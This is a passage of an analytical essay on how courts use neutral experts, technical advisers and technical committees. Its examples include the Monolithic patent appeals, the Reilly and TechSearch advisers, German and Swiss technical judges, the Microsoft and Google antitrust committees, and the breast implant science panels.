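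The trial judge, Claudia Wilken, found the electrical engineering "extremely difficult to understand" and, according to Kumar, said that expecting a jury to understand it was "foolishness". She appointed an expert under Rule 706 despite O2 Micro's objections. She told the jury that he was an independent witness whom the parties had jointly retained at the court's direction. His testimony supported Monolithic, and the jury found for Monolithic. According to the Federal Circuit's later opinion in *Monolithic Power Systems, Inc. v. O2 Micro International Ltd*, the jury found the patent invalid because the invention was obvious and had been on sale too early to qualify for a patent.

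O2 Micro argued on appeal that the appointment had interfered with its right to a jury trial. The Federal Circuit disagreed, because the case was "unusually complex" and the parties' experts starkly contradicted each other. O2 Micro also disputed whether older technology already contained three elements of its claims. Filewrapper's *Use of court-appointed expert not abuse of discretion* (2009) reports that the appeals court upheld the jury's view because Monolithic's expert, the neutral expert or both had testified that each element was there, and the older documents supported them. The judges could rely on the neutral expert's opinions because they were in the trial record, along with any answers he gave under cross-examination.

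Judge Rader still wrote that telling a jury about an expert's neutrality troubled the Federal Circuit "to some extent", and that judges should use Rule 706 only in "rare and compelling circumstances". *Federal Circuit Allows But Discourages Court-Appointed Experts*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, objected that the rule contains no such limit. Rader had cited one trial court and one treatise for the limit, while evidence scholars had urged judges for more than a century to appoint more neutral experts. The criticism of Rader's authorities seems fair, but it does not address his concern about juries. Calkins, Lange and Flores LaBoy (2009) wrote in *Court-Appointed Experts in Patent Infringement Cases* that the decision had left that concern "somewhat unresolved", and they expected it to return.

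The difficulty comes from Wilken's reason for the appointment. If jurors cannot follow the technology well enough to choose between two experts, they cannot follow it well enough to evaluate a third. They may simply believe the one the judge calls independent. Kumar reports that at least two other federal judges, William Young and William Conley, have worried about this influence. But jurors who cannot follow the evidence have to rely on something, and an expert's independence is probably a better guide than how confident each side's witness sounds. The verdict agreed with both the neutral expert and Monolithic's expert, so it doesn't show whether the jurors relied on the neutral expert. They may have found Monolithic's case convincing without help.

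The two companies were soon back before the same judge with related patents. In *Monolithic Power Systems, Inc. v. O2Micro International Limited*, in the Northern District of California, the court again thought that a jury would benefit from a neutral opinion. O2Micro objected to one candidate, Dr. Santi, because of his involvement in an earlier case. An expert who is reused needs less teaching, but is less neutral after taking a position on similar technology. Wilken (2009), in *Order Concerning Duties and Instructions for Court-Appointed Expert Dr. Seth Sanders*, appointed Sanders instead that May.

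### Advice that the parties never hear

A technical adviser gives no testimony, so the parties have nothing to cross-examine. Courts usually cite *Reilly v. United States* for this role, though it was not a patent case. In it, Selya (1988) reviewed an award of $11,037,964 to a girl whom a Navy doctor's negligence had left with severe brain damage. The trial judge had to estimate her lost earnings and the cost of her care over 70 years. The plaintiffs' experts disagreed on some points, and the government offered so little evidence that Selya called it "feeble".

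The judge looked for an economist to help him and did not tell the lawyers. The government found out by accident when one of its lawyers telephoned an economist the judge had already approached. The judge then confirmed his plan at a meeting, and the government did not object. He hired Arthur Mead of the University of Rhode Island and had two short conferences with him. The government complained only after it had lost.

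Selya upheld the appointment. He reasoned that Rule 706 applies to expert witnesses and that an adviser is not a witness, because he contributes no evidence. For the same reason, the government had no right to question Mead. Selya expected suitable cases to be "hen's-teeth rare", and he recommended three precautions for them. The judge should name the adviser to the parties before the appointment, so that they can object. The judge should also give the adviser a written job description, or spoken instructions on the record with the lawyers present. At the end, the adviser should swear an affidavit that he followed those instructions.

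None of this had happened in *Reilly*. Mead had no written instructions and wrote no report. Selya decided that Mead had contributed no evidence by relying on the judge's account and on an opinion that appeared to draw only on the parties' evidence. The judge's account may well have been right, but the argument is somewhat circular, because the government could have found out whether Mead had supplied new facts only by asking him. Even an honest judge might not remember which ideas came from the testimony and which from a conversation with an economist.

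Fourteen years later, in *TechSearch*, the Federal Circuit set out four guidelines for trial judges:

1. Choose a neutral adviser through a fair and open procedure, and deal with any allegation of bias or lack of qualifications.
2. Define and limit the adviser's duties, presumably in a document that all the parties can see.
3. Guard against information from outside the record.
4. Make the nature and content of the advice explicit, perhaps through a report or record.

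The fourth guideline goes well beyond Selya's precautions, because it is the only one that would let the parties see the advice. The third is weaker than it looks, because the court allowed advisers to draw on their own knowledge of the technology, which is also outside the record and is the reason for hiring them. If an adviser tells the judge something mistaken in private, the parties cannot correct it unless someone writes it down.

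Gajarsa found that the trial judge in *TechSearch* had done enough. The judge had appointed Dr. Hearn in November 1999, eight days after ruling on what the claims meant. Hearn agreed not to investigate the case, provide evidence or contact the parties or witnesses. He was supposed to file an affidavit at the end confirming that he had complied, but he never filed it. TechSearch suspected him of running his own experiments, citing bills that listed research, telephone calls, computer equipment and software. The appeals court did not think the bills proved anything, and it refused to overturn the judgment because of the missing affidavit. It noted that the judge had appointed Hearn before the appeals court decision from which it had drawn the guidelines.

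The court was probably right that the bills proved very little. But a party cannot answer advice it has to reconstruct from an invoice, and this is the best argument against private advisers. The timing makes the problem worse, because the judge had already construed the claims. Hearn's advice would therefore have mattered most in the comparison with Intel's chips, which is a question of fact. The judge then decided that comparison without a trial, which the law allows only when no reasonable jury could disagree.

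Judge Dyk thought that the adviser may have influenced the infringement analysis too heavily, and that the trial judge may have settled disputed facts. He still voted for Intel, because each claim had at least one missing element that his concern did not affect. Because a claim divides into elements, he could set aside the doubtful parts of the analysis and rely on the rest. He could not have done this if the trial judge had issued a single overall conclusion.

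Kumar defends private advice by comparing advisers with law clerks. Many Federal Circuit judges hire clerks with science degrees to explain technology to them in private. The parties have no say in choosing the clerks and never learn what they told the judge. Kumar asks why a trial judge should need four safeguards for the same kind of help, especially when only five of the Federal Circuit's twelve judges had science-related degrees. She also points out that the guidelines came from a dissenting opinion in a case that was not about patents. Luke Dauchot and Jeffrey Metzcar, writing in IP Litigator (2003), thought it "charitable" to say that the decision had even weak support in precedent.

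The comparison shows that the Federal Circuit is inconsistent, but it doesn't show that private advice is safe. Kumar herself finds the secrecy around clerks troubling. Her stronger argument is that without an adviser, the judge has to choose between two partisan experts, or listen to only one if the other side can't afford an expert. A private adviser could easily improve on that. A short written summary of the advice would keep most of the benefit and let the parties correct errors, although judges might ask fewer naive questions if they knew the lawyers would read the answers.

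Patent litigation also affects competitors who are not in court, because they need to know what a patent covers to avoid infringing it. Dauchot and Metzcar ask in their article's title how much technical advisers weaken this "notice function". If the meaning of a claim depends partly on a judge's unrecorded conversation with an adviser, nobody outside the case can reconstruct how the judge reached it.

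Kumar reported in 2021 that advisers were still rare overall, but that a few judges with many patent cases used them regularly. Judge Gilstrap in the Eastern District of Texas had several trusted advisers with backgrounds in patent litigation. They reviewed the parties' tutorials, explained the technology to him and helped him prepare for Markman hearings. This is close to what Selya said a judge may not do, which is appoint an adviser to give briefings on the law. Claim construction is a legal question, and somebody who has spent years litigating patents will have opinions about it. The parties can't easily tell whether a conversation about how a circuit works turned into one about what the claim means.

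### Judges who know the technology

Several European countries appoint technical experts as judges. A *technically qualified judge* usually has a science or engineering degree instead of a law degree, and decides cases together with lawyers. Kumar describes three versions of this arrangement.

Germany's Federal Patent Court decides whether patents are valid. More than half of its 102 judges are technical judges, who are former patent examiners with life tenure and the same status as the legal judges. Three of the five judges who hear a challenge to a patent are technical. The court rarely needs an outside expert, and a legal judge who doesn't understand the technology can ask a technical colleague.

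But Germany sends infringement cases to different courts, where the judges are lawyers. This removes the US constraint that a patent claim must have the same meaning for infringement and validity. A patent owner can argue for a broad meaning in the infringement court and win an order stopping a rival's sales. Years later, the Federal Patent Court may decide that the patent was never valid, sometimes because such a broad meaning also covers older inventions. Even if each court works carefully, the overall result can be wrong because the two courts read the same words differently.

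Until 2012, Swiss patent cases went to general courts in the country's 26 cantons, and many judges saw only one or two in a career. They relied on neutral experts appointed by the court. Martin Lutz, a Swiss lawyer whom Kumar quotes, described "almost blind reliance" on what those experts found. He thought judges were likely to accept even a largely mistaken opinion, because they lacked the knowledge to assess either the expert's conclusions or the parties' criticisms. This is one lawyer's view, but it suggests that letting the parties criticise an expert is not enough if the judge cannot assess the criticism.

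The national court that replaced the cantonal system had 27 part-time technical judges when Kumar wrote. One of them normally sits with two legal judges. When the technical judge has special expertise in the subject, the court must enter that judge's opinion in the record and let the parties comment on it. The legal judges get an explanation from a colleague who shares responsibility for the decision, and the parties can still point out mistakes in it. No adviser in *Reilly* or *TechSearch* worked under a disclosure rule like this.

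Many of the Swiss court's part-time judges also work as lawyers or patent attorneys, which often creates conflicts of interest in a small country. The court's president chooses who hears each case, which could in theory affect the result.

Kumar described the Unified Patent Court when it was still a proposal. It opened in 2023 and covers much of the European Union. Under its treaty, each central division panel has two legal judges and one technical judge. Local and regional panels have three legal judges and add a technical judge if a party or the panel asks. Appeals go to three legal judges and two technical judges. Some scholars fear that the court's judges will lean towards "technology-based values" and develop tunnel vision, because they may have little legal experience outside patents.

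Kumar thinks that technical judges probably make claim construction more accurate, but she acknowledges that the evidence is thin. The German court does not publish how individual judges voted. Switzerland introduced technical judges in 2012, but it moved patent cases away from inexperienced cantonal courts at the same time, so any improvement could have come from either change. Three-judge panels would cost too much for American trial courts, so Kumar suggests that Congress pay for a few busy patent courts to hire magistrate judges trained in one technical field, such as biology, and extend the idea only if the pilot works.

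## Antitrust cases: economists in chambers and technical committees

A judge in an antitrust case has to understand a whole market as well as a product. In the early 1950s, one judge hired an economist into his chambers to help him do this. Judges now tend to bring in outside engineers and economists later, after ruling that a company broke the law, to help carry out the remedy.

### Carl Kaysen's clerkship

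Judge Charles Wyzanski decided *United States v. United Shoe Machinery Corp.* in Massachusetts in 1953. United supplied most of the machines that American shoe factories used. It leased its most important machines instead of selling them, and the long leases made it expensive for a factory to switch to a rival. Wyzanski had hired Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist, as a law clerk to help him understand this market.

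Kaysen analysed how much power United had and how its leases helped protect it. He worked in the judge's chambers and did not testify, so neither side's lawyers could cross-examine him. He published an economic analysis of the case as a book in 1956, after the Supreme Court had already upheld Wyzanski's decision.

The private advisers in *Reilly* and *TechSearch* raised the same problem, but it is arguably worse here because a company's market power is usually the central question in a monopoly case, and economists often disagree about how to measure it. Wyzanski did have to defend his conclusions in a public opinion, so the losing side could attack any economic argument he adopted, though not advice he never mentioned.

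Wyzanski found that United had illegally monopolised the market, but he refused to break up the company. He changed the terms of its leases and ordered it to offer machines for sale as well. Such a remedy can prove too weak. In 1968 the Supreme Court held in the same case that a court can order further relief even after the period of the original judgment has passed. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) relies on that ruling to keep control of the Google search case.

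### Why the technical work now comes after the ruling

A court that breaks up a company can mostly leave the new companies to compete. But if it orders a company to share data or software with rivals, somebody has to check for years whether the sharing works. The company usually has good reasons to share as little as it can, and it knows its own systems far better than the people checking them.

The Google search judgment shows how many questions one ruling can raise. Google must give certain rivals information about every page in its web search index, including the page's address, when Google first saw it and last visited it, and a score for how likely it is to be spam. It must also share data about how people use its search engine. Someone then has to decide how often Google should hand over the user data, how to hide the identities of the people in it and which rivals can keep it secure,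 and the answers may change as the technology changes.

Judge Amit Mehta, who wrote the judgment, quoted a Supreme Court warning that courts should not impose a duty to deal with rivals unless they can "adequately and reasonably supervise" it. A judge with hundreds of other cases can't supervise such a duty alone. Delegating the work is also legally safer at this stage, because both *La Buy* and the decision that removed Lessig left room for masters to help after the judge had decided liability.

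### The Microsoft committee and the missing manuals

The Justice Department sued Microsoft again in 1998, and the courts found that it had illegally protected the Windows monopoly. A judgment in 2002 set the remedies and created a three-member technical committee, which Microsoft paid for. The government side chose one member, Microsoft chose another, and those two picked the third.

The 2002 judgment required committee members to be "experts in software design and programming", according to *Designing the Technical Committee for the United States v. Google Search Antitrust* (Arnao, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The committee had a presence at Microsoft's offices and could interview employees, read source code and test products.

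The judgment also barred committee members from testifying and barred anyone from using the committee's findings as evidence in an enforcement proceeding. If Microsoft and the government took a dispute back to court, the government had to prove its case with other evidence. These limits probably made it easier for engineers on both sides to talk openly, and they kept the committee from in effect deciding disputes itself. But they also left the judge with no direct way to question the people who understood the problem best.

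Most of the trouble came from Microsoft's *protocols*, the rules that computers follow when they exchange messages. Microsoft had to license the protocols that Windows computers used to communicate with Microsoft's server software, so that rivals could build servers that worked equally well with Windows. Rivals needed a complete and correct explanation of the rules to do this, but Microsoft's early documents were incomplete and hard to use.

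The committee's engineers tried to build working software from the documents, which is a much better test than reading them and giving an opinion. In 2006 Microsoft agreed to rewrite the documents. Much of the judgment was supposed to expire in November 2007, but the court extended it, largely because of the documentation. The last parts ended in May 2011, almost nine years after the duty began in 2002.

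Arnao and colleagues think the committee succeeded largely because it had deep access to Microsoft. They credit the committee with turning vague language in the judgment into measurable standards. It also seems to have found a defect that a judge would have struggled to see. It is less clear whether better manuals did much for competition, since a rival could have perfect manuals and still fail to win customers.

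### Five experts and a search engine

Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements shown with search results. In September 2025 he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser and chose data-sharing and licensing duties instead. He told the two sides to draft a judgment together. They submitted competing drafts, so he settled the wording himself on 5 December 2025.

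To receive Google's data, a company must become a "qualified competitor". It has to meet security standards, agree to audits, pose no risk to national security and show that it plans to invest and compete in search or search advertising. Qualified competitors can also get syndication, in which Google supplies search results or advertisements that they show to their own users.

The committee has a part in nearly all of this, but it mostly advises.

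| Question | What the committee does | Who acts on its advice |
|---|---|---|
| How often must Google share user data? | Recommends a frequency | The judge |
| How should Google protect users' privacy in that data? | Advises on safeguards | The plaintiffs, after which Google has up to six months to build the safeguards |
| Which companies qualify, and do they still qualify a year later? | Recommends security standards, carries out audits and advises on certification | The plaintiffs |
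| What should the licences say? | Helps the plaintiffs draft templates, with input from Google | The judge, who receives the drafts |
| Has Google broken the rules? | Investigates complaints and recommends solutions | The plaintiffs, who enforce the judgment |

Google can ask the judge to hear its objection to any recommendation about what the judgment means or requires. A qualified competitor's licence will forbid it to share or sell Google's data, but Courthouse News' *Federal judge largely sides with DOJ in finalizing remedy for Google search* reports that Judge Mehta let competitors petition the committee for an exception.

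The judge appointed the committee's three standing members on 21 January 2026. The Justice Department nominated Tammy Savage, a former Microsoft executive; a group of states led by Colorado nominated Gerry Campbell, a former AOL executive; and Google nominated John Abowd, a Cornell economics professor (Courthouse News, *Judge approves final members to committee crafting remedies to Google search monopoly*). Savage chairs the committee.

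Those three then selected two more people, and Mehta approved both in May. Dirk Bergemann is a Yale professor of economics and computer science who studies digital advertising auctions and markets for data. CJ Saretto is the chief technology officer of Axiom, a legal services company, and worked at Microsoft until 2015. Google did not oppose either appointment.

Two of the five members therefore used to work for Microsoft, which owns the search engine Bing and which Mehta expected to qualify easily. This means that the nomination process balances the parties better than it balances the companies that might benefit. It doesn't show that either member is biased, and people who understand the search business have usually worked in it.

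Google pays for everything, including the committee's members and their staff, equipment and travel, but it doesn't control the budget. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026), the plaintiffs approve both the annual budget and the people the committee hires, while Google gets a copy of the budget and advance notice of the hiring. The two sides were still discussing how much detail Google should see about the bills. This arrangement protects the committee from Google, which might want to underfund it, but also makes the committee more dependent on the plaintiffs.

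Access to the source code was a more immediate problem. Members have to sign a separate agreement before they can see Google's code and algorithms. Google produced its first draft of the agreement only on 14 April 2026, and the plaintiffs were still reviewing it on 4 May. The Justice Department called the agreement "imperative" for supervising the advertising auction, because the committee would need to look at Google's algorithms to understand changes to the auction. Until everyone signed, the committee had to work without source code access, which the Microsoft committee had found essential.

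### An instrument of the plaintiffs

The Google committee works for the Justice Department and the states, whereas a court-appointed expert is supposed to favour neither side. The court appointed the committee's members and Google nominated one of them, but Mehta called it an "appropriate instrument to assist Plaintiffs in their enforcement efforts" and borrowed a description of Microsoft's committee as the "enforcement arm of the government".

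Google argued that the committee should handle only questions of "technical competence" and that broad powers to investigate would bring back rules against retaliation and evasion that Mehta had already rejected. Mehta replied that the Microsoft committee had many of the same powers, and that the Google committee does not replace the plaintiffs' or the court's authority to enforce the judgment.

The plaintiffs had insisted in their written arguments that enforcement belonged to them. At a hearing in October 2025, they conceded that Google could object to almost anything and take the dispute to the judge. Mehta wrote that he was "frankly at a loss" to reconcile the two positions. He gave Google a broad right to object because both sides now agreed on it. But he was sceptical of their promise to bring him only important disputes, and said he was wary of refereeing "minutiae".

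Mehta justified the arrangement by placing the committee within the courts' long history of using appointed experts. There is some tension in this, because that tradition depends heavily on neutrality and the committee serves the plaintiffs. A judge can reasonably give extra weight to a neutral expert's recommendation because the expert is independent. The committee's recommendations deserve less of that extra weight, however capable its members are.

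The arrangement is easier to defend as a way of enforcing a judgment against Google. Mehta cited a long-standing rule that courts resolve doubts about an antitrust remedy in the government's favour once it has proved a violation. The plaintiffs need engineers to check on Google, which has engineers of its own. But if the committee makes a mistake that favours the plaintiffs, they have little reason to look for it. Google has both the motive and the knowledge to find it, so whether such mistakes are caught depends largely on what Google is allowed to see.

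### What Google may see

The committee gets much of its information from companies that compete with Google, or hope to. Some of it is extremely sensitive, such as a new search company's plans for unreleased products. By May 2026 everyone agreed that Google should see some of this material, but not on how much. After two rounds of filings, including the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* (2026), Mehta settled the dispute on 29 May.

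| Disputed material | Google wanted | The plaintiffs wanted | Mehta decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party information behind most recommendations | Everything the committee considered, as soon as it made the recommendation | Only what the committee relied on to support the important parts, leaving out duplicates | The plaintiffs' version |
| A company's business plan, when the committee recommends certifying it | Automatic access for Google's outside lawyers | The Justice Department would give access if Google believed in good faith that it needed it. The Colorado group would give none unless the judge reviewed the plan privately and ordered it | The Justice Department's version |
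| Requests to show confidential material to more people at Google, when its owner doesn't reply | Access, unless the plaintiffs called the request unreasonable within two business days | Google would have to ask the judge | Access for Google |

The most important dispute was over the words "relied upon." Google argued that they were too subjective, because the committee would decide for itself what it had relied on. It also claimed that the limit would deny it due process and cause delays, because it would have to ask for missing documents one at a time and each request could lead to another argument.

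The plaintiffs replied that broad access would scare off the companies whose help the committee needed. Courthouse News reports that Steve Fischer, the chief business officer of the rival search engine DuckDuckGo, warned against giving Google a "seat at the table" that would let it see competitors' future business plans. DuckDuckGo has an obvious interest in the outcome, but it is also the kind of company that would have to decide whether to talk to the committee.

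Mehta accepted the plaintiffs' argument. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026) gives Google each recommendation, its basis and the information supporting that basis. Google can ask for anything else it thinks might be important, and it keeps its right to object. Mehta trusted the committee to "fairly separate the wheat from the chaff". Google had also found no authority for giving a company that had already lost its case the same access to documents as before trial.

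An invented example shows how this affects mistakes. Suppose the committee recommends that Google share user data every three months. Three rivals have told the committee that older data would be useless to them. A fourth submitted a test in which year-old data worked nearly as well, but the committee set it aside because it thought the test was badly designed.

Under Mehta's rule, Google would see the three rivals' statements and could try to show that they were wrong, but the committee wouldn't have to disclose the test. Under Google's rule, Google would receive everything, including the test, and could argue that the committee had dismissed it too quickly. Mehta's rule therefore makes it much easier to expose bad evidence that the committee used than good evidence that it overlooked.

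Google's right to ask for more only partly fixes this, because Google has to guess what might be missing. It would probably think to ask whether anyone had tested older data. It would be less likely to ask about a problem nobody at Google had thought of, and an outsider's evidence would be most useful in that case.

The wider rule has a drawback that isn't visible in the example. If the fourth company had known that Google's lawyers would read whatever it submitted, it might never have sent in the test. Google could then check all of the committee's evidence, but the committee would have less of it and might make more mistakes to begin with. Nobody knows how large this effect would be. Mehta was predicting how companies would behave, and his prediction was reasonable because Google's rivals often depend on Google for advertising or search results.

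In ordinary litigation, the federal rules require an expert whom a party hires to testify to disclose the facts or data that the expert *considered*, the word Google wanted. But such an expert doesn't usually depend on voluntary help from the opposing party's competitors. The committee could restore some of the information lost under the narrower rule by describing the main evidence against each recommendation without naming the companies.

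The order also limits who can do the checking. It mainly concerns access for Google's outside lawyers and a few designated in-house lawyers. An engineer is more likely to notice a technical error, but Google must request permission before showing confidential third-party material to anyone besides these lawyers. If the company that supplied the material refuses, Google must go to the judge. Mehta ruled that a company that ignores the request loses its chance to object, which helps a little.

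Mehta put off deciding whether Google could read a company's business plan. He could imagine a company so obviously serious about competing that Google would not need to see its plan, and he expected to settle any real dispute when it came up. This seems sensible because revealing a plan would do large and foreseeable harm, while a mistake about whether one company qualifies would affect less of the remedy than a mistake about how all the data is shared.

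### A slow start

The judgment lasts six years, and Mehta expected the first year to be spent setting up the committee and its procedures. Picker (2025), in *Antitrust*, reprints the part of Mehta's earlier opinion that put the provisions on the committee into effect immediately, 60 days before the rest. Even so, the first three members were not fully at work until 30 March 2026, nearly four months after the judgment. They spent much of that time negotiating their contracts, a confidentiality agreement and protection against being sued.

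They then had to build a small organisation. By early May they had created a legal entity, hired a controller and a head of human resources, and started on a secure computer system. On 2 April they asked to interview a Google employee who understood its security standards. The plaintiffs say that a month later Google had identified the right person internally but had not given them or the committee a name. Google answered another request faster, producing documents about its existing syndication agreements within four days.

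The Justice Department thought that no competitor would receive data or search results before late autumn 2026 or early winter 2027. At a hearing on 30 October, Mehta expressed concern that the preparations were still dragging on, Koenig (2026) reported for the legal news service Law360.

Delay affects some parts of the remedy more than others. Syndication licences last five years whenever they begin, because Mehta rejected a Google proposal that would have ended them with the judgment. He agreed with DuckDuckGo that Google could otherwise prolong negotiations until the judgment expired. The duty to share user data, however, lasts only for the term of the judgment, so every month of preparation leaves competitors with one month less of access.

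On 16 November, Koenig (2026) reported in *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results* that the committee had advised Judge Mehta that Google's results could go to generative AI companies with *grounding* still blocked. Grounding means feeding search results to a chatbot so that it can base its answers on them. AI companies matter here because Mehta wanted to stop Google from extending its dominance in search to chatbots, and he had named OpenAI among the companies that would have no difficulty renewing their certification.

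A judge can't easily check some advice, such as the claim that a company can show search results to its users without also feeding them to its chatbot. The results would be on the AI company's own computers, so whether the claim is true depends on how well a technical barrier or an audit works in practice. Google can challenge the reasoning, but the judge would learn more from a test than from another round of argument, as happened with Microsoft's manuals.

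Koenig's report calls the committee "Justice Department-appointed", and the headline calls its members "DOJ Experts". Strictly, this is wrong, because Judge Mehta appointed the members and Google nominated one. The mistake is understandable, because Mehta described the committee as the plaintiffs' instrument.

If Google overturns the finding that it broke the law, the committee will have no remedy to supervise. Google and the plaintiffs have both appealed to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, and in May Courthouse News expected arguments later in 2026. Mehta refused that month to pause the remedies during the appeals, because no competitor was close to receiving anything and Google therefore could not show irreparable harm. He did require the Justice Department to give 45 days' notice before anyone gets access, so that Google can ask again for a pause.

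### A monitor for the advertising case

A second Google case will probably produce a similar committee. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema of the federal court in Alexandria, Virginia, found that Google had illegally monopolised some of the technology that websites use to sell advertising space. She refused to break up the company, and her opinion on remedies became public on 16 September 2026.

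National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case* reports that a monitor, supported by a technical committee, will have access to Google's documents, employees and source code. In the search case the committee itself investigates Google and advises the plaintiffs, so the ad tech committee may have less independence and a narrower job. The Indian Express' *Google should relax ad tech rules, appoint antitrust monitor, US judge finds* reports that the monitor will have less power than the government requested. The arrangement will last six years instead of the 15 the government wanted, and Judge Brinkema gave the two sides 30 days to propose the exact wording of the judgment.

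Digiday's *Can adland realistically reduce its reliance on Google's vertically integrated ad stack?* says that the parties must report on progress within 90 days after the judgment takes effect, much as the plaintiffs had to in the search case.

Brinkema tried to make Google's systems easier for outsiders to check. The government had wanted Google to publish the code that chooses the winning advertisement. She instead required technical documentation of how the choice works and a data file for each advertisement that shows the competing prices, any adjustments and why the winner won. A website owner can use that file to question a particular result without understanding millions of lines of code. The file is useful only if it accurately describes what the code did, and someone with access to the code still has to verify that.

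## Mass torts: answering one scientific question for thousands of claims

The committee in the Google search case helps enforce one judgment against one company. In a *mass tort*, thousands of people sue over injuries they blame on the same product or pollutant. The Los Angeles Times article *Wars of ‘Expert Witnesses’ May Be Headed for a Truce* describes two difficult questions in every mass tort: whether the product can cause the injury, and whether it injured a particular plaintiff.

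The first question is *general causation*, and the answer applies to everyone with the same disease and a similar exposure. The second, individual causation, depends on how much contact a person had with the product and what else could have made them ill. Compensation also differs from person to person. A court can therefore separate general causation from the rest and try to answer it once.

### What a single answer saves and risks

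Without a shared answer, the same experts repeat the same testimony to one jury after another. Juries may also disagree about whether a drug can cause a disease at a given dose, even though the correct answer is the same in every case. Thorn Rosenthal, a New York lawyer, told Business Insurance that a neutral panel would be a "great approach" when tens of thousands of cases depend on the same evidence (*Judge Convenes Medical Panel to Assess Breast Implant Claims*, 1997).

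The drawback is that one mistake can affect every claim. Suppose 10,000 people have the same disease and blame the same drug. If a separate jury decides general causation for each of them, and each jury has a 10% chance of being wrong, about 1,000 people will get the wrong answer. If one panel with the same 10% chance of error answers for everybody, the average is still 1,000, but there is a 90% chance that nobody gets the wrong answer and a 10% chance that all 10,000 do. A more careful panel with a 2% chance of error would lower the average to 200, but there would still be a 2% chance that every answer is wrong.

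This arithmetic treats the juries' mistakes as independent, which makes separate trials look safer than they are. Juries hear many of the same experts discuss the same studies, so a flaw in the research could mislead most of them. But the arithmetic also leaves out two advantages of separate trials, which are that conflicting verdicts show the evidence is in dispute and that later juries can hear about new research.

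### Four advisers in Oregon

In the early 1990s, thousands of women sued the makers of silicone gel breast implants. Many claimed that silicone had given them a connective tissue disease such as lupus. In June 1992 Judge Sam Pointer of Alabama took charge of the federal cases as a multidistrict litigation, and by October 1999 he had received more than 27,000.

Two judges asked neutral scientists for help with these cases, and *Neutral Science Panels* (Hooper, Cecil and Willging, 2001), written for the Federal Judicial Center, compares the results. The first was Judge Robert Jones of Oregon. Pointer had returned about 70 cases to him, including *Hall v. Baxter Healthcare*, and the manufacturers filed 25 joint motions to exclude the plaintiffs' experts. Jones appointed technical advisers because he wanted advice on those motions rather than more witnesses.

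Jones asked his first cousin, a retired biochemistry professor, to find the advisers. The professor started with about 75 names, but most of the people he contacted were too busy. A prominent Oregon rheumatologist had written in a local newspaper that implants did not cause connective tissue disease, and most of the state's other rheumatologists had endorsed the statement. The rheumatology adviser therefore had to come from Washington state. No local toxicologist was able or willing to serve, so Jones eventually used a biochemist, who joined after the main hearing and had only a few weeks to write his report.

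The hearing took four days, one for each scientific field. The parties' experts explained their views, and then the opposing lawyers, the judge and the advisers questioned them. Jones did not allow questions about bias or research funding. Afterwards he gave the advisers five questions about each of the plaintiffs' experts:

1. Do other scientists in the field generally accept the expert's reasoning and methods, or does something else support them?
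2. Are the data reliable?
3. If there are no conclusive studies of disease rates in groups of people, what other evidence could justify a conclusion about the cause?
4. Do the methods and data support the expert's conclusions?
5. Do the data apply to the disease in these cases? Research on a typical disease, for instance, may say little about an unusual form of it.

These questions are about whether the plaintiffs' evidence is good enough for a jury to hear, which was all Jones had to decide. None of them is about whether implants cause disease.

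The fourth question confused some of the advisers because it relied on lawyers' distinction between an expert's methods and conclusions. In *Daubert*, the 1993 decision that governs scientific evidence in federal courts, the Supreme Court had told judges to examine the methods and not the conclusions. Scientists do not separate the two so neatly, because someone can apply a valid method in the wrong way. Jones came to agree that there was no clear boundary.

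The advisers wrote separate reports and did not exchange them before sending them to the judge. The immunologist and the rheumatologist thought the plaintiffs' experts had little scientific support. The biochemist accepted the chemists' methods but thought some of their work was badly documented. The epidemiologist, who studies how often diseases occur in different groups, partly disagreed with the others. He thought the plaintiffs' epidemiologists had generally used sound reasoning and accepted methods.

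Jones excluded the plaintiffs' epidemiologists anyway. He found that none of the 16 studies they relied on showed a high enough *relative risk*, which is the rate of disease among women with implants divided by the rate among women without them. If 15 in every 1,000 women with implants develop a disease, compared with 10 in every 1,000 women without them, the relative risk is 1.5. About 10 of the 15 would have become ill without implants, so the chance that an implant caused any one of the 15 illnesses is 5 in 15, or a third. For a relative risk of R, the chance is (R − 1)/R, which is more than one half only when R is greater than 2. A civil plaintiff has to show that her claim is more likely true than not, so Jones wanted evidence that implants more than doubled the risk.

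This brings individual causation back into a question that was supposed to be about general causation. With a relative risk of 1.5, implants would cause disease in some women, but no woman could use the statistics to show that she was one of them. The epidemiologist could approve of a study that was useless to the plaintiffs in court, because he and Jones applied different standards.

In December 1996, Jones excluded the evidence that implants cause these diseases. He put the resulting judgment on hold until a national panel reported. The cases then settled, so no appeals court reviewed his use of the advisers. The plaintiffs had persuaded him to let the lawyers question the advisers about their reports, but he allowed only a short session, three days after the reports arrived. Almost all the plaintiffs' lawyers and several defence lawyers thought this was too little.

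### One panel for the whole country

One manufacturer had suggested a national panel in 1994, but Pointer refused because he expected it to be expensive and thought the science was changing too fast. By the spring of 1996, Jones and two New York judges were looking for experts of their own. The plaintiffs' national lead lawyers feared that local panels would multiply and overwhelm local lawyers. They asked Pointer to appoint one panel for the whole country, and one of them later called this "our last chance to keep the right to jury trials alive." The manufacturers now opposed the idea.

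Pointer agreed to the request in May 1996, and the New York judges dropped their own search. He appointed the panel under Rule 706, so its members were court-appointed experts. Six people spent months looking for active researchers who had neither studied implants nor taken a position on them. One of the New York judges had already chosen three of the six, and those three knew each other's work from an asbestos bankruptcy.

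This made neutrality easier to defend, but it excluded the people who knew most about implants. Neutrality was also hard to check. One candidate reported no conflicts over the telephone, then refused to sign a form confirming it. Six months earlier, the candidate had testified for a manufacturer for a five-figure fee. Toxicologists were especially likely to have worked for one of the companies. All four scientists Pointer eventually appointed had turned the job down at least once.

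Because judges had trouble finding experts, the American Association for the Advancement of Science set up a project that gives them the names of willing scientists. Hess (2001), in *Judges Cooperating with Scientists*, worried that the project would make technical advisers much more common without any federal rule to limit their use. That criticism applies less to Pointer's panel than to Jones's advisers, because Rule 706 gave the parties a right to question the panel's members.

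### What Pointer asked

Pointer discussed the questions with the parties and gave the panel written instructions. He asked how far existing research provided "a reliable and reasonable scientific basis" for concluding that silicone gel implants caused or worsened three kinds of condition:

- established connective tissue diseases, such as lupus
- unusual forms of these diseases, or some of their symptoms
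- problems with the immune system

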